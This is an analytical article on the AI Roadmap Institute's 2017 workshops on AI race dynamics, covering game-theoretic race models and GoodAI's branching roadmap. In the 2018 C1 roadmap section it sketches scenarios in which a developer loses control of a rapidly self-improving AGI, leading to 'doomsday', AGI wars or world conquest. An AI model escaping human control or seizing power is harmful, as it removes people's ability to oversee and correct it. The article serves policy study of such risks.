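# The AI Roadmap Institute's 2017 workshops on avoiding an AI race, and the prize round that followed

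## GoodAI, its roadmap institute and the theory of AI races

In May 2017 the AI Roadmap Institute, a small body set up by the Prague company GoodAI, held a workshop on how to keep competition to build general AI from crowding out safety work. A larger workshop followed in Tokyo that October, and in 2018 GoodAI paid $15,000 in prizes to six entries on the problem. The episode is interesting because GoodAI was itself trying to build general AI as fast as it could, and because the heads of the largest AI companies were debating the same problem in 2026.

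An AI race is a competition to be first to build or deploy a powerful AI system, in which each competitor has a reason to cut safety work or break agreements. GoodAI and its guests had in mind a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks at human level or above. They worried in particular that the first to succeed would gain nearly all the benefit and that the others would be unable to catch up.

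### Marek Rosa and the AI Roadmap Institute

Marek Rosa came to AI from video games. His studio, Keen Software House, had sold more than two million copies of *Space Engineers* by early 2017, and its success let him put $10 million of his own money into GoodAI. The company started in January 2014 and grew to about 20 researchers. In *First round of General AI Challenge just launched*, Rosa (2017) said the company's mission was to develop general AI "as fast as possible", to help humanity and understand the universe.

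Rosa (2016) mentioned in passing in August 2016 that GoodAI was considering an independent institute that would study only roadmaps to general AI. GoodAI presented the AI Roadmap Institute to the public on 8 December 2016, at a workshop of the NIPS machine learning conference in Barcelona, according to GoodAI's list of the institute's events.

For that workshop Rosa and Jan Feyereisl, who became the institute's executive director, wrote a short position paper, *Consolidating the Search for General AI*. It argued that AI researchers work inside narrow specialisms and lose sight of the whole, and that different groups use different terms for their plans. The institute would translate each group's roadmap into a common representation, so that readers could see where the plans branch, where they converge, and which stages still need research. These roadmaps were partly ordered lists of skills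 that a machine must acquire on the way to human-level intelligence, while those drawn at the race workshops were diagrams of possible futures. As a sample of the institute's daily work, the paper compared two training environments for learning machines, one of them GoodAI's own, and judged them complementary.

The institute was a GoodAI project in both funding and staff, so it is best to read its publications as GoodAI's. GoodAI's list of the institute's staff names seven people, six of whom, including Rosa and Feyereisl, have GoodAI job titles. The five outside collaborators and advisers included the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and Ryota Kanai, founder of the Tokyo company Araya. Rosa's 2016 post suggests that by "independent" he meant the institute would look only at the big picture and favour no particular way of building general AI.

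### The General AI Challenge

The position paper also proposed a prize competition worth millions of dollars. This became the General AI Challenge, which GoodAI launched on 15 February 2017 with a $5 million fund to be spread over several rounds and years. Rosa said GoodAI had identified open problems on the way to general AI and hoped outsiders would speed up the work and widen the range of approaches. He also hoped to recruit from the entrants. Quartz, reporting on the launch, described general AI as something "which only exists in the minds of science fiction writers for now".

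The first round, with $50,000 in prizes, was about gradual learning, the ability to use existing skills to learn new ones with less data and computing power. Entrants had to build an agent that exchanged bytes of text with a simulated teacher and received reward signals in return. The tasks built on a set Facebook researchers had recently proposed, and each new task reused skills from earlier ones. GoodAI would then test the agents on tasks it had withheld. Commenting on Rosa's announcement, a programmer named Frank Buss predicted that nobody would write a program that solved all the tasks. He had tried the simplest example himself and failed. Martin Poliak of GoodAI replied that some human testers had also got stuck at the start, though each task had been solved by at least one person.

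More than 500 people from 56 countries registered for the round and 13 submissions came in, but no agent completed the whole evaluation, as Rosa (2017) reported in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge*. The jury named no winner, but to reward the effort it split a $7,000 second prize for the best idea among four finalists, including the former NASA astronaut Dan Barry.

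Rosa announced in the same post that the next round, which turned out to be the last, would be about avoiding an AI race. GoodAI's *General AI Challenge* page lists a total of 698 registrations and 72 submissions for two rounds. The cash awards on its *Round results* page add up to $22,000, less than half of one per cent of the fund.

The first round paid people to bring general AI closer, which fits oddly with the second round's aim of dealing with the dangers of a race towards it. GoodAI answered that it wanted to speed up the search for *safe* general AI. Whether anyone can do that without intensifying the race depends on how races work, and the workshops started from an existing theory about this.

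### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

*Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017), the report on the May 2017 workshop, argues that the first AGI will improve exponentially, so others will struggle to catch up and moving first will be decisive. It also argues that safety work is slow and tedious, so developers in a hurry may drop it. The report cites *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) on this danger, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that later appeared in a journal. Its acknowledgements include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who took part in the 2017 workshop.

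In the model, each of *n* teams has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

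A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams at full enmity, *e* = 1, know each other's capabilities. The leader has 0.8 and the follower 0.5, a lead of 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.3. The follower can then win by dropping its own safety to 0.19, for a score of 0.31. This gives it only a 19% chance of success, but at full enmity a win by the leader is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.3, where the follower would need less than zero safety to get ahead. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of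 disaster.

In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, and less enmity means less risk throughout the model. At *e* = 0.5, the same leader could choose a safety level of 0.6, because the follower would then rather see a fairly careful rival win than win recklessly itself.

The surprising result concerns what the teams know. If no team knows any capability, not even its own, cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* times *e*. But the cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability, *x*. Setting *n* = 2 in their formulas gives the risks below.

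| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk of disaster, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | Risk of disaster, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | lead/*e* | 42% | 67% |

The race is always safest when teams do not know where they stand, because they cannot tell when cutting corners would help them win. Two teams that know they are nearly level will drop almost all their precautions. Public knowledge is never safer than private knowledge at full enmity, but it can be when enmity and µ are both low.

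The maximum capability µ matters because precautions can change a team's score by at most 1. When µ is large, capability decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. The only equilibrium when µ is close to zero is for teams to take no precautions. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when µ is high and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

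Armstrong and colleagues therefore advise building trust, merging projects and steering research towards methods where risk-taking brings little advantage. They add that teams should sometimes keep their progress secret, but admit that this can hinder trust. Afanasjeva and colleagues accept this point and warn that some forms of cooperation that seem intuitive might make AI development less safe.

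But the model supports the workshop's starting point less than the citation suggests. Armstrong and colleagues assume that neglecting safety raises the risk of disaster and that coming first brings a large prize. They then derive how far competitors will cut safety if both assumptions hold.

### What later models changed

The result about information has held up least well. In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. Revealing capabilities then makes rivals race harder if they turn out to be close and relax if they turn out to be far apart. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead makes victory nearly certain.

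A second weakness is that the teams choose once and never see what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and once the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to the pace of safety research out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be an equilibrium. Secrecy makes breaking a mutual slowdown more tempting, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Secrecy is therefore harmful in this model, which reverses the advice of 2013. The newer model seems the better guide for a world in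 which companies watch each other and react month by month.

How bad a disaster is compared with losing also matters. Armstrong and colleagues give disaster a payoff of zero, so a team at full enmity loses no more from a catastrophe than from a rival's success. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND think tank study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) make the comparison explicit for two countries. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying, both countries are likely to hurry, even where both would gain from slowing down together. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable.

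*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the loss from a catastrophe exceed the whole value of winning. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race where small leads matter a lot will both race if the loss is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause too. The exact numbers should not be relied on, because the 15% is the researchers' reading of expert surveys, and a "pause" in the model still ends with one state winning safely, which makes it milder than a real moratorium.

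Greater danger does not always restrain firms, either. In one version of the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a dangerous technology keeps creating risk after firms stop improving it. A severe but constant risk then cannot stop the race, because firms already exposed to it have little future left to protect. They hold back only if the risk grows with each further step. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also face risk during a pause, but they benefit from waiting because safety research catches up.

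The danger of a race also depends on how far off the prize is. In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated teams that imitated the most successful strategies. Teams that began safely and then copied their rival's last move kept unsafe development in check when the prize was far off, but not when it was near. If cutting corners made a team one and a half times as fast and the risk of disaster was between 33% and 78%, the population drifted into unsafe development even though everyone would have done better by staying safe. Han and colleagues concluded that a race with a near prize needs outside rewards and sanctions, and that announcing AGI as imminent may itself make the race more dangerous.

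This work is all theoretical, and there is little evidence on how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up about 340 participants and had them choose repeatedly between a safe step and a faster, unsafe one. Neither raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% nor participants' general attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe step. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker. That effect only just reaches statistical significance in one full version of the analysis and misses it in another, and the researchers had not planned the test in advance. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the disaster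 feared at the 2017 workshop would affect everyone.

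## The Prague workshop and its roadmaps

Six people met at GoodAI's head office in Prague to talk about the AI race, when only the first of these models existed. Afanasjeva and colleagues date the meeting to Monday, 29 May 2017. GoodAI's events page lists it as "AI Race Roadmapping & Safety Assurance" and dates it to 28 May. In both accounts, the question was how general AI research can avoid becoming a race in which developers neglect safety to deploy powerful but unsafe AI sooner.

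Four of the six worked at GoodAI, according to its staff list. Olga Afanasjeva was chief operating officer, Marek Havrda was strategy adviser, Martin Poliak was a senior research scientist, and Feyereisl held a research post and ran the institute. Martin Holec came from the department of information and library studies at Masaryk University in Brno. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, was the only participant from an established safety research centre. The same six wrote the report, *Avoiding the Precipice*. They called it "step 0" and said the problem also needed behavioural economists, psychologists, game theorists and security experts, which was one reason for opening it to the public through a prize round.

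The report by Afanasjeva and colleagues came out in early September 2017, although GoodAI's copy is dated 2 November. GoodAI's notice of the report is dated 6 September. Rosa's *AI Race Avoidance* (2017), the blog post announcing the report, is now also dated 2 November, but it describes the October workshop in Tokyo as upcoming.

### Timescales and viewpoints

The participants soon found that a roadmap depends on when its makers expect AGI. Plans for the next few years look very different from plans for the next century, yet each affects the other. Afanasjeva and colleagues suggested working with probabilities instead of choosing one horizon, for example by asking what roadmap would suit a 25% chance of AGI within 15 years and a 75% chance of it in 15 to 400 years.

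The numbers were only an example, and an odd one, because they leave no chance that general AI never arrives and put dates as far apart as 2033 and 2417 in the same bracket. But the idea behind them is sound. Someone who thinks general AI is probably far off, but gives it a one in four chance of arriving within 15 years, has good reason to start preparing now. Neither of the roadmaps in the report includes the suggestion.

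Competitors may also disagree about how close AGI is, and the report warns of a "Boy Who Cried Wolf situation". If people announce AGI too often and too early, developers, safety researchers and investors stop trusting each other's forecasts. They may then disbelieve a correct one and underestimate the risk that a rogue developer is about to deploy something unsafe. Han and colleagues later found a different reason for caution in their simulations, where unsafe development became more attractive when the prize seemed near. Neither argument does much to help someone who sincerely believes AGI is near decide whether to say so.

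The report also recommends drawing the same race from several viewpoints, since a government faces different decisions from a company or a rogue developer. The participants listed the actors, their possible actions, the environment of the race and the states it might pass through. When they worked through the actors' dilemmas, they often found that cooperation would spread safety measures and ease the race.

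The report gives no payoffs for the dilemmas, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this finding. In a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of failed cooperation, both players would do better if both cooperated, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Showing that cooperation would help everyone is therefore not enough to show that the players would cooperate.

### Trust, alliances and a safety helpline

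Afanasjeva and colleagues assume that any sensible developer wants to keep its AI from harming its creator and humanity, and that even a malicious one would not want to harm itself. This is probably right, but wanting to avoid harm does not ensure that developers take enough precautions. In the race model, no team prefers a disaster to any other outcome, yet teams still cut their precautions. The report calls for a "robust incentive" that would push even unknown developers towards AGI that is beneficial or at least controllable, but does not name one.

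It instead offers a way to build trust gradually. Developers would begin with cooperation that requires little of them, such as training talent together or working with safety researchers, and move on to harder matters as they got to know each other. Closer ties between companies and safety experts would also help information move upwards, eventually to regulators. The participants thought safety researchers would persuade more people with working prototypes than with theory alone.

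The report's best argument is that developers who disagree about when AGI will arrive could still work together. Some safety problems, such as understanding how an AI system reaches its outputs or keeping it free of bias, already matter for existing products and will presumably matter for AGI too. A company that expects AGI in ten years and one that expects it in a hundred can both gain from solving them. The report refers here to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, now heads the AI company Anthropic.

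Four proposals follow. Safety research should be open and transparent, anyone should be able to use it free and anonymously, alliances should welcome new members, and those members should join gradually, starting with issues that matter little for competition. The weakness of gradual entry is that a company that intends to break away when AGI is close has every reason to behave well until then, so good conduct on minor issues is weak evidence of how a company will act when the stakes are high. Early cooperation may still be worthwhile for the habits and contacts it creates.

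The second proposal, and the most original, is "a kind of 'AI safety helpline'" that developers could consult without revealing who they are or what they are working on, and so without fear of losing a competitive edge. It is one of the few ideas in the report that could reach a developer who refuses to join any alliance. It would work best for general advice. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which the report cites, Bostrom (2017) considers the possibility that the right way to control an advanced AI depends on the details of that particular system. If so, the helpline could not give developers the specific advice they needed on control unless they disclosed those details.

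The AI Whistleblower Initiative now runs a service for employees with some of these features. It takes questions from insiders through an encrypted, anonymous tool, puts the questions confidentially to independent experts and passes back the answers. Insiders who remain worried can get help finding legal advice. *Launching Third Opinion*, which announced the service, says that a former insider at a leading AI lab helped develop the concept, and that users should not include confidential information. The service is meant to help a worried employee judge whether something is wrong, whereas the Prague helpline would have helped the developer make its system safer.

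### The case for openness

Afanasjeva and colleagues call transparency essential to solving the world's most dire problems, including the AI race. They add that it may prevent excessive regulation and "unreasonable political control that could hinder AI research". A company building general AI would naturally like this second reason, but it has little to do with whether openness makes a race safer.

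The report cites a race model by Armstrong and colleagues in which teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. This conflicts with the report's advice less than it seems to, because the model concerns knowledge of who is ahead, while the report's concrete proposals concern safety research. A team can publish a method for controlling AI without revealing how close it is to finishing its own.

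Bostrom writes that sharing safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it does not reveal too much else. He argues that openness about capabilities has mixed effects, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race. Openness about algorithms and source code makes the competitors more equal, which takes away the leader's room to be careful. Suppose testing a control method takes six months after the AI is otherwise ready. A developer with a two-month lead would fall behind if it ran the tests, or if it adopted a safety measure that made its AI much slower.

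Bostrom's proviso complicates two of the workshop's other suggestions. Safety research on working prototypes is likely to reveal something about what they can do. Training talent together spreads technical knowledge between rivals, and so tends to narrow the gap between them. The report presents joint training as a modest first step, but it may be an example of the cooperation that the report warns could reduce safety. That warning is one sentence long and gives no examples.

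Cooperation could still be worthwhile, because it may also reduce enmity. When the teams know each other's capabilities, safety in the model depends on the lead divided by enmity, so a joint programme that halves both leaves safety unchanged. The programme improves safety if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than the lead, and worsens it if it reduces the lead by more.

Later theory, such as the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, is more favorable to openness about capabilities, unless a small lead almost guarantees winning the race. The workshop report assumes that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a lasting advantage, but that leaves open whether the company slightly ahead today will get there first.

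Fudenberg and Koh calculate the lead a firm can gain by secretly breaking a mutual slowdown. If the firm can hide its progress for a time *L*, and safety research moves at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, it can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. With a delay of six months and safety research at half speed, the lead is three months of full-speed work, and the rival cannot close the gap. Firms may therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the company. None of the workshop's four proposals includes such a commitment. When Rosa announced the report, he listed the right level of transparency and how to demonstrate it among the open questions.

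On this evidence, the workshop was right to want open safety research, but it should have specified who should learn what, and when, instead of treating all transparency as good.

### Two ways to draw a roadmap

The report contains two example roadmaps, drawn by different methods. The first is a timeline of the period before AGI, read from top to bottom. An arrow for time links a series of "states of affairs", and shapes in different colours mark the actors, actions and risk factors that matter most at each stage. It works as a checklist of who and what to watch. But it shows only one line of development, so readers cannot use it to compare possible futures, which was the report's main reason for drawing roadmaps.

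The second method produces a branching diagram in which each node is a state of affairs and each link is a decision by one of the main actors, such as a company or a government. Green marks good outcomes, red marks bad ones and orange marks those in between. The example starts when an imaginary company, C1, becomes the first to develop AGI, and follows the dilemmas C1 then faces.

Afanasjeva and colleagues note that GoodAI made this second diagram before the workshop. It therefore did not come from the discussion in Prague, which dealt mainly with the years before AGI because the participants wanted to prevent a race rather than repair its effects. Even so, the C1 diagram was the one GoodAI developed further.

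### The C1 roadmap of 2018

GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* appeared on 28 September 2018 with a new version of the diagram and a commentary. It has three scenarios, which divide into six main paths.

| Scenario and branch | Safety consortium? | End states |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe deployment, then very fast self-improvement | No | Doomsday, or a coexistence that benefits only some people |
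| 1. Unsafe deployment, then slower self-improvement | Yes, after C1 loses control | Powerful and safe AGI |
| 2. Private development, then collaboration | Yes, growing into "United AI" | Powerful and safe AGI |
| 2. Private development in secret, several AGIs | No | War of AGIs, or a stable balance with either great inequality or abundance |
| 2. Private development in secret, C1 monopoly | No | World conquest, great inequality, abundance, or C1 leaving Earth |
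| 3. Gradual transition from narrow AI | Yes, for narrow AI | Any of several, depending on the creator's motives |

In the first scenario, C1 has AGI while its rivals are still racing to finish theirs. C1 grows anxious, deploys the system before making sure it is safe, and loses control of it. What happens next depends on how fast the AGI improves itself. If its developers cannot keep up, humans no longer control the future, which depends on the AGI's goals. In the milder outcome, some people merge with the AGI and enjoy its benefits while others are left out. If the improvement is slower, the AGI disrupts the economy so badly that the affected groups form a safety consortium with C1, regain control and rebuild the AGI openly.

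The second scenario begins with developers who see AGI mainly as a source of economic and social power. They keep their research private and join alliances only for publicity, but they do a lot of safety work. The first branch point is whether they start to collaborate. If they do, a few companies may begin with low-stakes safety issues, much as the Prague report recommended, and eventually join an international organisation to develop AGI together. GoodAI calls this organisation "United AI", after the United Nations. Its members would share algorithms as well as safety work, and GoodAI expects a good outcome because all the world's available talent could contribute to safety and testing.

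If the developers stay secretive, the outcome depends on how many of them end up with AGI. Several could have it because of a leak, because rivals catch up, or because C1 gives its system away. The owners might then fight for absolute control or settle into a balance like the one after the Second World War, with a separate economy for those who have AGI. C1 might instead keep its monopoly through security and a loyal team, and what happens then depends on its intentions. It could conquer the world, share the benefits, or keep them for itself. It could also lose interest in the rest of humanity and leave to explore the universe without anyone noticing.

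Change is slower in the third scenario. Narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, gradually takes over more jobs, and a consortium forms to deal with its safety. The companies that will later build AGI learn to trust each other in the consortium, although GoodAI notes that a company working only on AGI might not join. Governments have time to raise money to support people who lose their jobs, perhaps with a universal basic income. When AGI arrives, the outcome again depends on what its creator wants.

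Even in the "powerful and safe" outcome, AGI may automate most jobs, and governments without AGI may be unable to tax the companies that have it. GoodAI suggests that people could claim a share of the new economy through an inclusive alliance, which would then resemble a welfare state.

### What the roadmap can support

GoodAI concludes that one of the keys to avoiding doomsday or a war of AGIs is collaboration between the main actors, through a safety consortium or United AI. The diagram seems to support this because, as the table shows, both paths to powerful and safe AGI include a consortium, while the paths to doomsday and war do not.

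But GoodAI chose which paths to draw, and none shows a consortium forming and then failing because a member cheats, one company takes control of it, or an outsider reaches AGI first. Rosa had asked in 2017 how anyone could guarantee a safe future if there were "unknown non-cooperators". The 2018 roadmap touches on this problem by leaving AGI-only companies outside the narrow-AI consortium, but it doesn't show what they do next. Adding a few paths on which the consortium fails would make cooperation look much less reliable.

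The paths that GoodAI did draw also give the consortium a smaller role than the conclusion suggests. In the first scenario, there is no time to form one if self-improvement is too fast, so it cannot help in the case where people would need it most. In the third, the result depends on the creator's motives even with a consortium. Under a monopoly, C1 can bring about abundance without one.

United AI would end the race by merging the competitors, which is one of the remedies that Armstrong and colleagues recommend. Bostrom distinguishes between making AI do what its designers intend and getting whoever controls it to serve the common good. United AI addresses the first problem by pooling talent, but GoodAI also does not say who would govern United AI or what would stop its strongest members from using it as a monopolist would.

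Governments play a small part in the roadmap. They mostly collect taxes and support people without work, and in GoodAI's commentary no government stops C1, seizes its AGI or builds one first. That is a large omission from a roadmap about an advantage great enough to conquer the world, possibly because it takes the viewpoint of a company much like GoodAI.

Something similar had happened at a 2009 workshop, where 13 experts tried to agree on a technical roadmap to human-level AI. They failed, partly because researchers tended to favour roadmaps that matched their own work. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019), which describes the workshop, proposes using graphs of linked scenarios instead. This is essentially GoodAI's second method. One such technique brings about 20 people together for several days and typically produces 30 to 50 scenarios,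 compared with two to eight in traditional exercises. More people and more scenarios would have made it harder for one company's assumptions to shape the whole diagram.

The roadmap also gives no probabilities, but this is a weaker objection than it may seem, because scenario planning prepares people for several futures without forecasting which will happen. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) explain in *Polyscene* that a scenario must be possible but need not be likely, and that planners do not rank scenarios by plausibility. The oil company Shell had worked through a scenario of disrupted supply before the 1973 embargo, and was better prepared because it had not relied on a single forecast. GoodAI said it wanted a few vivid examples, some deliberately extreme, to provoke discussion, and C1's secret departure from Earth does no harm for that purpose.

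GoodAI draws general lessons from a handful of selected scenarios that have no probabilities attached. These can show that a consortium might help, but not that it is a key to safety, since that depends on how often consortiums form in time and how often they hold together. GoodAI also says that a "jobless society" seems inevitable, but mass unemployment appears in its scenarios because GoodAI put it there.

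*Polyscene* offers one way to reduce this dependence on hand-picked stories. Its users write down what each actor can do and what can follow from it, and a program then generates every outcome reachable within a set number of events. Abdelwahed and colleagues tried this on six countries as of January 2021, with a limit of five events. Five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war in the scenarios, including all three pairs that actually did by January 2026. This was not a forecast, because the researchers wrote the rules after those wars had begun. The program also explores only the moves that its users think of. Still, if users gave C1's rivals the option of leaving United AI, the program would show them outcomes in which the rivals left.

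## The Tokyo workshop and the prize round

GoodAI held its next workshop on the AI race in Tokyo on 13 October 2017, at the offices of Araya, the company run by the institute's adviser Ryota Kanai. Rosa mentioned in December that it followed the city's AI and Society Symposium, and this timing probably made it easier to gather guests from abroad.

Fourteen people took part, and only Rosa and Afanasjeva came from GoodAI. Four worked for other companies. Kanai and two colleagues were from Araya, and Hiroshi Yamakawa was from the Dwango AI Laboratory, the research arm of a Japanese media company. Another four came from organisations that study the long-term effects of technology. Shahar Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh were from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Stephen Cave was from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also in Cambridge. The fourth was Jaan Tallinn,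 an early Skype engineer who had helped to found Ó hÉigeartaigh's centre and the Future of Life Institute. The rest were Danit Gal of Peking University, two other academics and a journalist from *Scientific American*.

The workshop participants' two tasks were to map the race and design the prize round. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote the report for GoodAI. They expected the military and big companies to be involved in any solution, but nobody at the workshop came from an army, a government or one of the American and Chinese companies then leading AI research.

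The Tokyo report also covers a broader problem than the Prague workshop did. It is about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society drastically, whether it is AGI or a very strong specialised system. It keeps the earlier fear that developers would neglect safety or break agreements, and adds the fear that only a few people would share in the benefits.

### From avoiding a race to managing one

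The Prague workshop had asked how to avoid a race, but some participants in Tokyo doubted that this was the right aim. They argued that competition is natural, helps people focus and brings out the best solutions, so a race could be a useful stimulus. Too much compromise might produce a plan so diluted that it made no difference. Rosa and colleagues concluded that GoodAI should try to "guide, manage or mitigate" the race rather than avoid it.

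The argument from competition is weak for a race to transformative AI, because the fastest developer wins and a disaster would hurt people who never chose the product. The argument works for ordinary products because customers can reject a bad one, and its maker then loses money.

A better reason for managing the race is that it may be impossible to prevent. Rosa and colleagues point out that developers may hurry whether they want to help humanity, dominate the economy or just cut costs. The report also cites Edward Geist, who argued in the title of a 2016 article that it was already too late to stop an AI arms race.

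*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives some support to the other side. It says the race is usually seen as a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that the gains from winning may be smaller than they look, and that racing makes a catastrophe more likely and rivals more likely to race. If so, a country or company could have selfish reasons to hold back, but it would still need to believe that its rivals would respond to its restraint.

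The workshop's best suggestion for managing a race was that "it needs to be okay to come second". In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this amounts to lowering enmity. In the earlier example, where the leader is ahead by 0.3, the leader can take full precautions once enmity falls to 0.3.

To get there, Rosa and colleagues suggest a "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment best known from the philosopher John Rawls. Developers would write the rules as if they knew that someone else would build transformative AI first, which would give them good reason to make the winner share. This is a sensible way to write rules, but the veil is imaginary, and a developer that later finds itself ahead will want to change them. The first open question in the report is how to get the winner to keep earlier agreements and share the benefits.

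Governments might enforce such agreements, but the report gives more weight to the risk that they will regulate too much. It compares excessive rules to a total ban on alcohol or gambling, which can lead people to drink or gamble in secret, but acknowledges that well-designed regulation can reduce harm.

Avin's later work suggests that governments may have to play a larger part. At the time of the Tokyo workshop, Avin was already making a superintelligence add-on for the video game *Civilization 5*. He later helped develop *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise in which players run governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Companies in the games generally stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority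 internally. Cooperation usually occurred only when governments imposed it, for example through nationalisation or a partnership with companies, and deception was common even then.

These findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, and players may take risks in a game that they would avoid in real life. Still, competing companies in the games seldom managed to cooperate without help, although the games were partly meant to teach players about the dangers of AI.

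### The danger of race talk

A month after the workshop, two of its participants finished *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. The choice between avoiding and managing a race leaves out the second kind of risk. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the description reflected real changes, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead the world in AI. But they warned that the description, like a race itself, could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance and could make conflict more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. The paper shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society.

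*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) discussed the same argument a year later. It argued that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely, because it encourages people to think in terms of insiders and outsiders.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article based on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives some evidence of how people use the story of an AI race. It traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models said it would let China take the lead. The article also reports that China's main plan for AI focuses on spreading applications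 through the economy and does not mention AGI, although the heads of several Chinese AI companies have said they want to build it. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Contributors to a collection of Cambridge essays share the worry that it could be self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

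In the California case, opponents of a safety rule used race talk against it, which is one of the harms that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. It is harder to show that race talk made anyone build AI faster. Transformer reported one anecdote about its effect abroad. At a conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the opening line of the US government's AI plan, which declares a race for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for safeguards in China.

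GoodAI dropped "avoidance" from the name of its prize round but kept "race", and one of the round's aims was to make more people aware of the race. The Tokyo report defends this kind of publicity by arguing that if a race is already under way, keeping quiet about it gains nothing. That is reasonable, because anyone who wants to reduce a danger has to describe it. But warning people about a race spreads the belief that one is happening, as does calling on them to win it.

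### Three paths and a list of assumptions

The workshop's map of the race shows three ways AI might develop. On the transformative AGI path, a general system quickly changes society, and its owner probably takes all the gains. "Swiss Army Knife" AGI is a collection of specialised systems that are general only when combined. Different companies might own different parts, so power would be more evenly balanced. On the narrow AI path, companies compete to build the best system for each task, and their progress gives little indication of how close AGI is.

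The report gives historical examples of two of the possible outcomes. Its example of winner takes all is Britain, which used its technological lead to build an empire covering about a quarter of the world's land by 1900. Its example of rivals advancing side by side is the early space race between the United States and the Soviet Union. The British example is weak, because Britain still had powerful rivals in 1900 and its lead had taken generations to build.

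The participants also wrote down assumptions about the race and set one or more counter-assumptions against each.

| Subject | Assumption | Counter-assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The race in 2017 | Companies are competing for talent and for gradually better narrow AI | They are already racing to AGI, or running several separate races |
| The race in possibly 15 years | A widely recognised, winner-takes-all race to AGI that improves itself | Gradual competition continues, or limited resources stop anyone from taking everything |
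| Size of project | AGI needs a large, well-funded project with heavy infrastructure | A few insights are critical, and small groups could have them |
| Data | AGI needs large datasets | AGI can learn from a few examples, as people do |
| Control | Limits on money and political influence easily restrain AGI and its creators | AGI can make money on the stock market |
| Self-improvement | Progress is steady or slows down | Progress speeds up beyond a certain level of ability |
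| Main constraint | Talented researchers | Money, computing power and government support matter too |
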